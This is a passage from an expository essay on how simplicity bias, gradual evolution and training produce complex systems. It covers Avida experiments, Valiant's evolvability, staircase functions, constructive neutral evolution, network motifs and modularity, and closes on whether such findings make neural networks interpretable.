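A bias towards simple functions does not help a network whose task requires a complex one. When Mingard and colleagues discarded all functions above a chosen level of complexity, the networks typically could not fit the training data if the target function was more complex than that. With more training examples, the complexity of the functions the networks learned clustered more closely around that of the target.

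*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes simplicity bias as a trade-off. A learner adopts a more complex rule only if the rule shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. If a rule takes 1,000 extra bits to state and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the saving matches the added length after 10,000 examples. For a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a rule that saves one bit on one token in a million would save 10 million bits in total, so it could add up to that many bits to the model's description. On this view, with enough data, a vast number of specialised rules can give the shortest overall description, so simplicity bias does not prevent a model from learning them.

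The bias has most influence when several solutions fit the data equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature. They still classified perfectly after the researchers scrambled the complex features, but scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance.

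The bias also depends on the network's components. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of the functions that untrained networks compute. Networks with the popular ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, almost always computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine functions, complexity rose steeply as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low. Multiplying internal values together, as language models do when they combine information from different words, raised complexity. The researchers also built a network with no preference for low or high frequencies, but it was practically useless.

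To test how this affects learning, Teney and colleagues trained networks to add up several whole numbers between 0 and 15, divide the sum by M, and decide whether the remainder is at most half of M. As the sum grows, the correct answer flips back and forth, and it flips more often when M is small. ReLU networks could learn the training examples perfectly for M = 10, 7 and 4, but they answered new examples correctly only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions answered new examples correctly for all three values once the researchers adjusted the strength of the bias.

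Teney and colleagues suspect that ReLU and residual connections became popular because their bias suits most real data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues later used a program to search for the best activation function for each task (*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, 2025). For image classification, the program found functions almost identical to ReLU and the similar GeLU, but for several other tasks, it found functions that favour more complexity. If simplicity bias depends on parts that engineers can replace, it does not follow from training being gradual.

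### Simple functions in untidy networks

Most of these network experiments measure the complexity of the function a network computes, and none measures how orderly the network's parts are. Mingard and colleagues calculated complexity from the list of 128 answers. Such a list can always be described in about 128 bits or fewer, but the networks that produced it had more than 10,000 weights, so a network with very disorderly parts can still produce a simple list of answers.

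The explanation for simplicity bias even gives some reason to expect tangles. Simple functions are common because many different settings of the weights produce them, and most of those settings need not be tidy. Of the twelve settings that make the two-input unit always output 0, ten have at least one nonzero weight, although setting both weights to zero would not change the output. Training may remove such superfluous parts, but a function's being simple is not evidence that training has removed them.

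## How small steps build complex systems

Simplicity bias influences which outcomes a search reaches first, but it does not limit how complex a system can become over many steps, because each improvement can be the starting point for another. Small steps can also add complexity without improving the system. Biologists disagree about how much of the complexity of organisms arose in each way, and the answer affects what someone who takes such a system apart should expect to find.

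### A complex function in digital organisms

Darwin reasoned that an organ like the eye must have evolved through many intermediate forms. Biologists can rarely trace all of them, because most are extinct and the fossil record is incomplete. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), avoided this problem by studying computer programs that copy themselves. In their software, Avida, each program is a "digital organism" whose genome is a sequence of instructions from a set of 26. Copying errors occasionally replace, insert or delete an instruction. A population has room for 3,600 organisms, and each new one displaces another, so organisms that copy themselves faster become more common.

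The researchers rewarded nine logic functions, which operate on strings of 32 bits. An organism that output a correct answer received extra processing time, so it copied itself faster. The simplest functions doubled its speed, and the most complex one, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction in the language is NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to fetch the inputs, store intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

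All populations started from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the nine functions. When all nine functions earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it, although they tested more genomes on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). Both numbers are a negligible fraction of the 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length.

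No particular simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. In 36 other environments, the researchers removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations.

Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful population step by step. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Yet EQU depended on that change. When the researchers reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism lost that ability. A gradual path to a complex function can therefore include a change that sharply lowers fitness.

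### Irreducible complexity

The biochemist Michael Behe, a critic of evolutionary theory, calls a system irreducibly complex if removing any one of its parts stops it from working. He argues that small steps cannot produce such a system directly, because a version with one part missing would be useless, so selection would not preserve it.

The first organism that performed EQU contained such a system. Its genome had 60 instructions, and Lenski and colleagues replaced each in turn with an instruction that does nothing. In 35 cases, the organism could no longer perform EQU. Yet its parent, which could not perform EQU, differed from it by a single mutation. Of the 35 instructions, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and 26 of those had appeared in the lineage before any organism performed EQU.

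Behe's argument overlooks the possibility that the parts had other uses before the whole was complete. Of the 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, which had already earned rewards. *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, presents the experiment as a problem for proponents of intelligent design. The experiment refutes the general claim that gradual evolution cannot produce irreducibly complex systems, but it does not show how any particular organ evolved.

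One possible objection is that the researchers made EQU too easy to evolve by rewarding simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that EQU never evolved without them. This reply defends the logic of the experiment, but it doesn't show how often such a convenient series of rewards occurs in nature. The rewards were also very large, since few mutations in nature double an organism's rate of reproduction.

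Other organisms can make some of the intermediate steps toward a complex trait advantageous. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes a later version of Avida with parasites. A parasite infects a host by performing one of the logic functions that the host uses to take up resources. A host escapes infection if it relies on functions the parasites cannot perform, so the parasites make new functions advantageous.

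### Evolvability and parity functions

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which functions selection can reach in a realistic time. In his model, an organism has to respond to n conditions, such as the presence or absence of certain proteins. Each condition is either +1 or −1. An ideal function f gives the best response, also +1 or −1, to every combination of conditions x. The organism's actual responses follow another function, r, and its performance is

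performance = average of f(x) × r(x)

over the combinations that it encounters. A performance of 1 is perfect, and a performance of 0 is no better than tossing a coin.

In each generation, a limited number of mutants face a limited sample of conditions. If any perform better than the current organism by more than a set margin, one of those replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that performs about as well does. Selection depends only on total scores, not on which conditions an organism got wrong. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process can get arbitrarily close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, without the population or the number of generations growing too fast (n² or n³ is allowed, for instance, but 2^n is not).

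Selection can produce a rule such as "respond only if conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all +1". Suppose all combinations of conditions are equally common, and mutations add, remove or swap conditions in the organism's rule. An organism that always responds is wrong seven-eighths of the time. Requiring condition 1 reduces its error rate to three-eighths. Requiring the irrelevant condition 4 instead reduces it to a half, because the organism responds less often. Once the rule includes all three relevant conditions, removing an irrelevant one improves performance. Valiant proved that selection succeeds for every rule of this kind if all combinations are equally common.

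Parity functions are very different. A parity function is +1 if an odd number of the conditions in a certain set are +1, and −1 otherwise. For a set of three conditions, this is simply the product x1x2x3. Suppose an organism has evolved the function x1x2, which uses two of the three correct conditions. Multiplying it by the ideal function gives

x1x2x3 × x1x2 = x3

because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. The average of x3 is zero, so the organism's performance is zero, the same as if it had used x1 alone or two irrelevant conditions. Every wrong set scores 0, and the right one scores 1. With 30 conditions there are about a billion possible sets, and the scores give no hint that one wrong set is closer than another.

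Organisms that compute other kinds of function would not do much better. For any function, the squares of its performances against all 2^n parity functions add up to 1, so it can score 0.1 or more against at most 100 of them, however large n is. Using an earlier theorem by Michael Kearns, Valiant concluded that parity functions are not evolvable under any representation when all combinations of conditions are equally common.

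Yet parity functions are simple, because a list of the relevant conditions describes one completely. They are also learnable, since a program that can examine individual examples, instead of only total scores, can find the list efficiently by solving a set of equations. A short description therefore does not guarantee that selection can find a function.

The environment also matters. If each condition is independently +1 three-quarters of the time, its average is 0.5 instead of 0. When the ideal function is x1x2x3, an organism that always outputs +1 then has a performance of 0.125. Using x1 raises this to 0.25, x1x2 gives 0.5, and x1x2x3 gives 1. Each correct addition doubles performance, so selection can favor every step toward the ideal function.

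Valiant's limits apply to a single stage of evolution with one ideal function. The functions that evolve in one stage can supply the inputs for the next, and a sequence of stages can build circuits of any complexity "as long as each layer is on its own beneficial". Valiant calls this evolvable target pursuit and suggests that it would produce systems made of many small modules.

### Staircase functions

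Gradient descent also has difficulty with products of many inputs, and intermediate stages help it in much the same way. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer network with 30 inputs, each +1 or −1, on two targets. One was the product of the first ten inputs. The other was a "staircase", x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and so on, ending with the same product of ten. With identical settings, the network made no real progress on the single product but learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up its terms from shortest to longest. It learned the staircase even though that target has a longer formula and includes the hard product.

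The three-input case, which Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, analysed, shows why. The network has d inputs, and only three of them affect the target. At the start of training, all its weights are small. The push that gradient descent gives to a unit's weight for input xi is then roughly proportional to the average of target × xi. For the target x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the relevant products are

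target × x1 = 1 + x2 + x2x3

target × x2 = x1x2 + x1 + x1x3

target × x3 = x1x3 + x1x2x3 + x1x2

Every term except the 1 averages zero over random inputs, so at first only the weight for x1 grows. As it does, x1 begins to affect how strongly the unit responds to its other inputs, because the activation function is curved. The push on the weight for x2 now also depends on the average of

target × x1 × x2 = x2 + 1 + x3

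which is 1, so this weight grows too. Once both weights have grown, the average of target × x1 × x2 × x3 comes into play. It is also 1, and the weight for x3 starts to grow. Each term that the network picks up makes the next one detectable.

If the target is x1x2x3 alone, its product with any one or two of these inputs averages zero. Only its product with all three has a nonzero average, so gradient descent pushes on each of the three weights only to the extent that the other two are already nonzero. With d inputs, starting weights are typically about 1/√d, so the initial push is about 1/d. For 100 inputs, that is about a hundredth of the push that the weight on x1 receives at the start in the staircase.

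Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a general measure called the leap. A target's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one of its terms introduces, when the terms are put in the order that makes this number as small as possible. The three-term staircase has a leap of 1, and x1x2x3 alone has a leap of 3. With d inputs, the number of training steps should grow roughly as d for a leap of 1, and as d^(leap − 1) for larger leaps. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that means 100 steps for the staircase and 10,000 for the single product.

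Adding an intermediate term to the target can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to learn it. By the same formula, learning the product of six inputs out of 100 takes about 100^5, or 10 billion, steps. If the target also includes the product of the first three, the leap falls from 6 to 3 and the estimate falls to 10,000 steps.

The general formula is a conjecture, though Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with a modified form of training, normally distributed inputs, and a restricted class of targets. One of the known exceptions is the function x1 + x2 + x1x3 + x2x4, which introduces one new input at a time but stays the same if x1 is swapped with x2 and x3 with x4. In the idealised training that Abbe and colleagues analysed in 2022, this symmetry keeps the corresponding weights equal, so the network never learns the function exactly.

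Staircases can be any length, so these results do not limit how complex a learned function can be. They imply that small steps can easily reach a complex function only if it has learnable intermediate stages or the inputs contain some other hint about it. Nobody knows how much of the structure in language or images resembles a staircase, and the theorems assume independent inputs, but the inputs in real data are not independent. If networks do learn this way, someone trying to explain one could look for the simpler functions it built the complex one from.

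### Complexity that accumulates without benefit

The trypanosomes that cause sleeping sickness belong to a group of single-celled organisms called kinetoplastids. Many genes in their mitochondria (the structures that supply the cell with energy) do not encode a working protein directly. The cell copies each of these genes into RNA and then inserts and deletes letters, sometimes at dozens of places, before it can make the protein. The proteins are ordinary, and related species make equivalent ones without any editing.

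Such cases led biologists at Dalhousie University in Canada to propose in the 1990s that complexity can grow without being useful. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) explains the theory, which Arlin Stoltzfus set out in 1999. Gene duplication is the simplest example.

Suppose a gene does two jobs, and a copying error produces a second copy of it. Stoltzfus calls the spare copy an excess capacity, because the organism does not need it. A mutation then stops the first copy from doing job A. This would have been harmful before, but the second copy still does job A, so the mutation has no effect on fitness. It can spread through the whole population by genetic drift, the random changes in how common a variant is from one generation to the next. Later, another mutation stops the second copy from doing job B, and it spreads in the same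 way. The organism now needs both genes to do what one gene did before. Selection played no part in these steps, but it now removes mutants that lose either gene.

This process tends to run in one direction, because there are more ways to damage a gene than to repair it. A mutation that restored exactly the lost function could reverse the last step, but further damage is more likely and increases the dependence. The theory also allows for slightly harmful mutations, which can spread in a small population because chance can outweigh a slight disadvantage.

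Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues compare this to a clock whose central gear has its own power source. Someone adds another powered gear, which makes no difference. Then the central gear loses its power, and the added gear keeps it turning. Now the clock stops if anyone removes the added gear, though it keeps time no better than it did originally.

The theory gives a similar account of RNA editing. Enzymes with other functions happened to be able to edit RNA. Errors could then accumulate in the mitochondrial genes without doing harm, because editing corrected them in the RNA. Eventually there were so many that the cell could no longer do without the editing machinery.

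*Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* calls this outcome an "accidental dependency" and applies the idea to RNA that has no function. Such RNA can persist where selection is weak, and may by chance start doing some of what an existing part does. If mutations then weaken both, the organism may come to need both.

The theory also has some experimental support. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* cites an experiment by Finnigan and colleagues on a ring of proteins in a fungal enzyme that pumps hydrogen ions. They showed how gene duplication and the loss of shared abilities can turn a ring of identical proteins into one that needs several different kinds.

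### Robustness and overwired genomes

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank reaches a similar conclusion in *Robustness and complexity* (2023), starting from the body's defences against cancer. Some mechanisms stop damaged cells from dividing, and others make them self-destruct. If evolution adds another defence, a failure in one of the existing ones matters less, so selection on the older defences weakens and they become less reliable. Removing the new defence would then leave the body relying on older ones that have decayed, so the new defence persists. Frank calls this the paradox of robustness.

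Frank's clearest example is computer storage. Computer centres used to buy expensive, highly reliable hard drives. They later spread their data over many drives with partial copies, so that the failure of a single drive no longer destroyed any data. Engineers then switched to cheaper drives that fail more often. The drives got worse because reliability was no longer worth its cost, not through random drift as in constructive neutral evolution. Frank thinks that many parts of organisms decay for the same reason. Engineers can discard a design and start again, but evolution can only modify existing systems.

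Frank (2017), in *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?*, applies this to the control of genes. Proteins that attach to DNA, chemical marks on it, the way it folds and several types of RNA influence how active a gene is. Hundreds of genetic variants affect a trait such as height. Frank calls genomes overwired because an engineer would design a control system with far fewer connections.

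A simple model shows how robustness could cause this. Suppose a trait is the average of n factors, each of which fluctuates independently with variance σ². The trait's variance is then σ²/n, so adding factors makes it more stable. Four factors with a variance of 1 give the trait a variance of 1/4. If evolution increases the number to 16, the trait's variance falls to 1/16, and selection against fluctuations in individual factors weakens. If each factor's variance then rises to 4, the trait's variance returns to 4/16, or 1/4. But going back to four factors would now raise it to 1. The system has four times as many parts and needs all of them to keep the trait as stable as it was originally.

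Frank offers other explanations too. Regulatory factors with tiny effects may accumulate by drift until the rest of the genome has adjusted to them and depends on them. Dense wiring may also be useful, because when hundreds of connections each affect a trait slightly, mutations can adjust the trait in small steps and selection is less likely to get stuck.

The last explanation is the basis of Frank's comparison with neural networks. Large networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, yet they often perform well on new data. *Robustness and complexity* describes this as an unsolved puzzle. Frank suggests that if densely connected systems are good at learning, overwired genomes may have helped life adapt.

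The comparison is more useful for explaining how dense wiring might help than where it comes from. Engineers fix the number of weights before training begins, so a neural network does not acquire its connections through a ratchet. But a large network has a lot of excess capacity from the start. Parts of it might come to depend on each other without any benefit, though the comparison alone is not evidence that they do.

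Frank (2024), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning. I*, gives an example in which the wiring reveals little about the function. A network of 20 units receives a fluctuating signal. Its sparse connections are random, so none was chosen for a purpose, and they never change. Learning adjusts only a simple statistical formula that reads the state of the units. The formula can predict the signal's future values well because the network's state retains information about recent inputs. Frank suspects that some biological circuits began like this, and that selection was often too weak to make them more orderly.

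### The case for selection

The traditional view is that complex features evolve because each increase in complexity is an advantage. Extra parts use energy and give harmful mutations more targets, so selection should remove parts that contribute nothing. It is also hard to see how drift alone could assemble something like an eye, whose many parts work together to form an image. In Avida, EQU never evolved without rewards for simpler functions, even though neutral mutations were plentiful.

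Adaptationists can also explain some of the cases that look useless. In one account of RNA editing, the errors in the mitochondrial genes came first, perhaps during a period without oxygen, when faulty mitochondria did little harm. When oxygen returned, selection favoured editing because it repaired the damage. Supporters of constructive neutral evolution argue instead that the ability to edit existed before the errors, so the organism was never seriously impaired. Both accounts predict the present system, and the order of events is very difficult to recover.

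Comparing populations of different sizes could test the neutral view. Drift is stronger in small populations, so they should accumulate more unnecessary connections in their gene networks. Bacteria tend to have huge populations and relatively sparse gene networks, while animals and plants have smaller populations and more complicated networks, which fits the neutral view. But a large genome may also harm bacteria more, because it can slow their reproduction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of drift. Frank points out that comparing closely related species with different population sizes would be a stronger test.

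The evidence for useless complexity is strongest in molecules, where biologists can show that a simpler version does the same job. Frank says the logic of the robustness ratchet must be right, but admits that convincing biological examples are hard to find. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, extend the neutral theory to animal behaviour, but acknowledge that evidence there is limited. *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, published in January 2026, finds no consensus on why the maximum complexity of life has increased, and suggests different processes may dominate at different scales.

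The two explanations can also apply to the same feature. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that the first ribosomes, which build proteins, consisted entirely of RNA. Proteins that attached to this RNA may have compensated for its defects and so become necessary without improving the ribosome. Selection acting on those proteins could later have made the ribosome more efficient.

### Parts with and without a purpose

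If a system evolved through useful stepping stones, an investigator can ask what each part is for and expect an answer, but a part may serve several functions. In the first organism to perform EQU, most of the instructions needed for EQU also served other functions, so removing one could disrupt several abilities at once. A part's original purpose may also have disappeared. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it destroyed at least one function that the parent could perform.

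Where complexity accumulated without benefit, the same question can mislead. Removing the added gear from the clock will show that it is essential, and an investigator may conclude that it improves the clock. The investigator can still say accurately that the gear drives the central gear, but the clock's performance does not explain why the added gear is there. An account of the mechanism has to include it even though a simpler clock would keep the same time. To find out whether a part is superfluous in this sense, an investigator needs to know the system's history or compare the system with a relative that works equally well without the part.

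Redundant parts cause a further problem, because removing one has no effect if another can take over. In one Avida population, only 17 instructions appeared to be essential for EQU, fewer than the 19 in the researchers' own program. Lenski and colleagues found that the genome was partly redundant, so disabling one instruction at a time had missed some of what EQU used. Disabling instructions in pairs would expose some of these backups, but a 60-instruction genome has 1,770 pairs, and a network with a million units has about 500 billion.

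## The case that evolved and trained systems are orderly enough to understand

A synthetic biologist once used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit, then asked an electrical engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused to analyse it, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, tells this story in *Book Review*. He says the biologist saw the same problem throughout biology. In the biologist's view, evolution connects parts at random, so people can take an organism apart and simulate it without ever understanding it more deeply.

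Wentworth used to agree, and thought the same about neural networks. One major reason he changed his mind was Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits. Alon argues that although evolution tinkers at random, it keeps arriving at the same small set of circuit designs, and that people can understand them.

### Recurring patterns in a bacterium's genes

The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4,500 genes for proteins and controls them with about 300 transcription factors. These are proteins that respond to particular conditions, such as hunger or damaged DNA, by raising or lowering the activity of certain genes. Some of those genes encode other transcription factors, so the factors form a network. Mutations can easily make any factor regulate any other, so without selection one might expect the network to look random.

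Alon compared a map of 424 nodes and 519 connections from this network with random networks of the same size. In a random network, each connection has a 1 in 424 chance of leading back to its starting node, so such a network has about 1.2 self-regulating loops on average. The real network has 40. Another pattern, the feed-forward loop, occurs 42 times, compared with about 1.7 times in a random network. Biologists call such over-represented patterns "network motifs". Apart from self-regulation, the bacterial network has almost no feedback loops, and most nodes have one regulator or none.

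In a feed-forward loop, factor X controls gene Z both directly and through a second factor, Y. Each of the three connections can activate or repress, so there are eight types, but two of them make up 80 per cent of the loops in the real network. In one of these, all three connections activate. If Z needs both X and Y, this loop filters out brief signals. Suppose Y takes 10 minutes to build up to an effective level. If a signal switches X on for 5 minutes, Z never switches on. If the signal lasts an hour, Z switches on after 10 minutes and switches off as soon as X does. In the other common type, Y represses Z, so Z becomes active at once and then declines as Y accumulates, which produces a pulse.

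Instances of these two motifs contain at most 166 of the network's 519 connections, and fewer if any instances share a connection. The map also includes only the connections that biologists have detected, so it may look tidier than the real network if complicated wiring is harder to detect.

A more basic objection is that motifs may exist for reasons other than their usefulness. The complex-systems researchers Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde have argued since 2006 that motifs may be spandrels, by-products named after the triangular spaces that appear between arches whether or not the architect wants them. Their paper *Evolving complexity* (2019) calls for seriously reconsidering whether selection and design principles are the main causes of network structure. *Convergent Evolutionary Paths in Biological and Technological Networks* illustrates how duplicating genes and adding or deleting links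 can generate three common motifs. For example, suppose factor X regulates both itself and gene Z. If a copying error duplicates X, the two copies regulate each other as well as Z. If one copy then loses its effect on the other, a feed-forward loop forms without selection.

If real networks grow like this, a purely random network is the wrong comparison, and an excess of motifs does not show that the motifs are useful. Simple duplication explains the pulse-producing loop less well, because that loop needs two opposite effects on Z, and a new copy of X has the same effect as the original. Repeated patterns can help an investigator whatever their origin, since the analysis of one loop is a good starting point for analyzing the next. But the investigator can't assume that every loop exists because it filters signals or produces pulses.

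### How noise limits the possible designs

Alon's other main argument is that the number of molecules in a cell fluctuates, and only a few designs work reliably despite this. This argument does not depend on counting motifs.

Suppose a cell measures a signal from outside with receptors that activate messenger molecules inside. If the receptors only activate, a cell that happens to have 20 per cent more of them than average will register a signal 20 per cent too strong. Some real receptors also deactivate the messenger, which looks like wasted effort. With R receptors, the two rates are

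activation = a × R × inactive messengers

deactivation = d × R × active messengers

where a and d depend on the strength of the signal. The messenger level settles when the two rates are equal. R then cancels out, which leaves

active messengers / inactive messengers = a / d

The number of receptors now affects how fast the cell responds, but not the level that it settles on.

Another apparently wasteful process is kinetic proofreading, which reduces errors in ribosomes and the immune system. After binding a molecule, the system uses energy on a side reaction and waits. If the molecule falls off during this delay, the system has to start again. Wrong molecules fall off sooner than right ones. Suppose 1 per cent of the bound molecules are wrong at first, and half of the right ones but only a hundredth of the wrong ones stay bound through the delay. The error rate then falls to about 1 in 5,000.

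Alon describes a computer search that gives the most direct evidence that few designs work. Researchers looked for biologically plausible chemical systems that could lay out a body plan correctly even when cells produced too much or too little of a signalling molecule. Only a few tiny regions of the parameter space worked, and all of them used a similar mechanism. In such cases, someone who knows what a system does and what noise it tolerates can make a good guess at how it works. However, this kind of search is possible only for systems simple enough to simulate many times.

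Textbook examples are also a biased sample. Alon could include only mechanisms that biologists had already worked out, and these were probably among the easiest. They are weak evidence about, say, how a mathematician's brain finds a proof. Defenders can reply that a mechanism nobody has explained yet may still be explainable, and that people have often been wrong to call a system hopeless. How strongly a failure to explain a system suggests that it is opaque depends on who has tried and how hard. These replies are reasonable answers to someone who has already given up, but they don't show what proportion of biological mechanisms are orderly.

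### Simon's two watchmakers

A separate argument for order starts from how complex systems arise. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and combines ten larger units into a watch. Each of his watches takes 111 assemblies of ten pieces.

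Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time either man adds a piece. Tempus completes a watch without interruption with a probability of 0.99^1,000, or about 43 in a million. Hora completes an assembly with a probability of 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. The average number of pieces that a watchmaker has to add before finishing an assembly of n pieces, including those lost to interruptions, is

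(1/0.99^n − 1) / 0.01

This comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus. For Hora it is 10.6 per assembly, or about 1,170 for the whole watch, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000 times because he counted only five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts reach all ten.

Simon concluded that hierarchies are common in nature because they are the complex forms that have time to evolve. Many of them are also modular, or in his term "nearly decomposable". His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. After those first hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures. An investigator can likewise study each module of a nearly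 decomposable system separately in the short run, and needs only a summary of the other modules in the long run.

The parable assumes that unfinished work falls apart, which may be true when molecules assemble but is a poor model of later evolution. An organism that has evolved half of a complex trait can survive and reproduce without storing that half in a separate unit. In Avida, for example, EQU shared most of its instructions with the simpler functions that helped it evolve, so stable intermediate stages can speed up evolution without leaving separable parts. Training is even less like Tempus's workshop, because a program can save all the weights and resume from them later.

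### Evolving modules on a computer

Simulated evolution towards a fixed goal usually produces tangled networks, like the circuit that the engineer refused to analyse. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that increase fitness but reduce modularity. But organisms are modular at many scales. Biologists can fuse parts of different proteins without destroying their functions, and can turn a fly's antennae into legs by altering specific genes.

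Nadav Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005 that changing goals explain the difference. In their experiment, which Wentworth describes in *Evolution of Modularity*, they evolved logic circuits and changed the goal every 20 generations, but kept most of its subgoals. A circuit might first have to compute whether x differs from y *and* z differs from w, and later whether *either* pair differs. Both goals require the same two comparisons. If the circuit has a module for each comparison, it can adapt by changing only the part that combines them, whereas a tangled circuit may need many changes at once. Circuits that evolved under changing goals became modular, and they reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits with a fixed goal.

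If this theory is right, parts of an organism whose task never varies should be tangled. Wentworth's example is the ribosome, which does much the same job everywhere, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Kashtan and Alon, working with Merav Parter, also tested the theory on real bacteria and found that metabolic networks tend to be more modular in species from more variable environments.

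However, changing goals do not reliably produce modularity. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in some types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in ways that preserve subgoals. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating the targets for simulated gene networks did not increase modularity under any combination of parameters.

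Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a cause of modularity that does not require a changing goal, which is that connections use resources. A nerve fibre, for example, takes material to build and energy to run. They evolved networks with eight inputs, representing the pixels of a simple retina, to report whether the left and right halves both contained certain patterns. In one set of runs, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other, it also favoured shorter total wiring, though wiring counted only a quarter of the time.

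Modularity is measured here by a score called Q, the share of connections that lie within modules minus the share expected by chance. A network made of two equal halves with no connections between them has a Q of 0.5. After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the wiring penalty and 0.18 without it. In 56 per cent of the runs with the penalty, the most modular way to divide the network in two separated the left inputs from the right ones, which never happened in the runs without it. The median network with the penalty answered every case correctly, while the median network without it scored 98 per cent. When the task changed to reporting a pattern on *either* side, networks that had evolved with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

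A further search showed why selecting for correct answers alone had not produced modules. Both tangled and modular networks can solve the task perfectly, so selection for performance does not favor either. The perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, were highly modular. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016) found that a connection cost can also produce modules within modules, as in Simon's hierarchies. Without the cost, hierarchy did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

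Wiring costs also increased modularity, though to a lower level, in a task that needed information from all eight inputs and did not divide into left and right subtasks. So a module in the wiring need not have a separate, identifiable job.

A system may also become modular because it must do several different things. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* considers gene networks that must produce new patterns of activity in some conditions while preserving old ones in others, much as different tissues use the same genome differently. Modules keep the patterns from interfering with each other. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that specialization promoted modularity more strongly in networks with fewer connections, and that random disturbances to the network's starting state contributed to this effect.

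### From organisms to neural networks

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use the biological analogy to argue that people can fully interpret neural networks. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent favours systems for being easy to understand. But organisms have limited energy, space and materials, and these constraints create common motifs that biologists can find. Networks have constraints too, including the number and size of their weights and the operations their architecture allows. Gurnee and colleagues expect these constraints to produce recognisable motifs as well.

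Their own experiments show that a shortage of neurons can make a network harder to read, whereas a penalty on connections made Clune's networks more modular. They tested seven language models for neurons that respond to particular features of text, covering more than 100 features in all. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to a single feature, such as whether the text was Python code, but many in the early layers responded to numerous unrelated phrases. A model has fewer neurons than it has features to detect, so it can represent a feature by a combination of neurons that also serve other features, which researchers call superposition. Sharing neurons causes little confusion between phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors", because they cannot both occur at the same place in a text.

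Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Researchers would divide a network's behaviour into simpler functions, locate the parts responsible for each, and check their account by rebuilding the mechanism. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, too many to examine one by one, but Kästner and Crook argue that a single pattern can involve many weights and recur many times, which greatly reduces the effective complexity. They cite an image classifier in which researchers could describe a curve-detecting circuit of about 50,000 weights in a few sentences.

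They also expect discoveries in one model to help with others, because systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar solutions. This reasoning resembles Alon's argument that few designs tolerate noise. They answer the objection that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain by noting that AI researchers have far better access to the system they study. That access is a large advantage, but it does not make a network's mechanisms any simpler.

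### Does ordinary training favour modules?

Ordinary training has only loose counterparts of the conditions that produced modules in the evolutionary experiments. Its goal does not change as it did in Kashtan and Alon's experiment. Each step uses different examples, but when the steps are small, the weights respond mainly to the average over many samples. The need for specialisation is a closer match, since a language model has to write code and hold conversations with the same weights.

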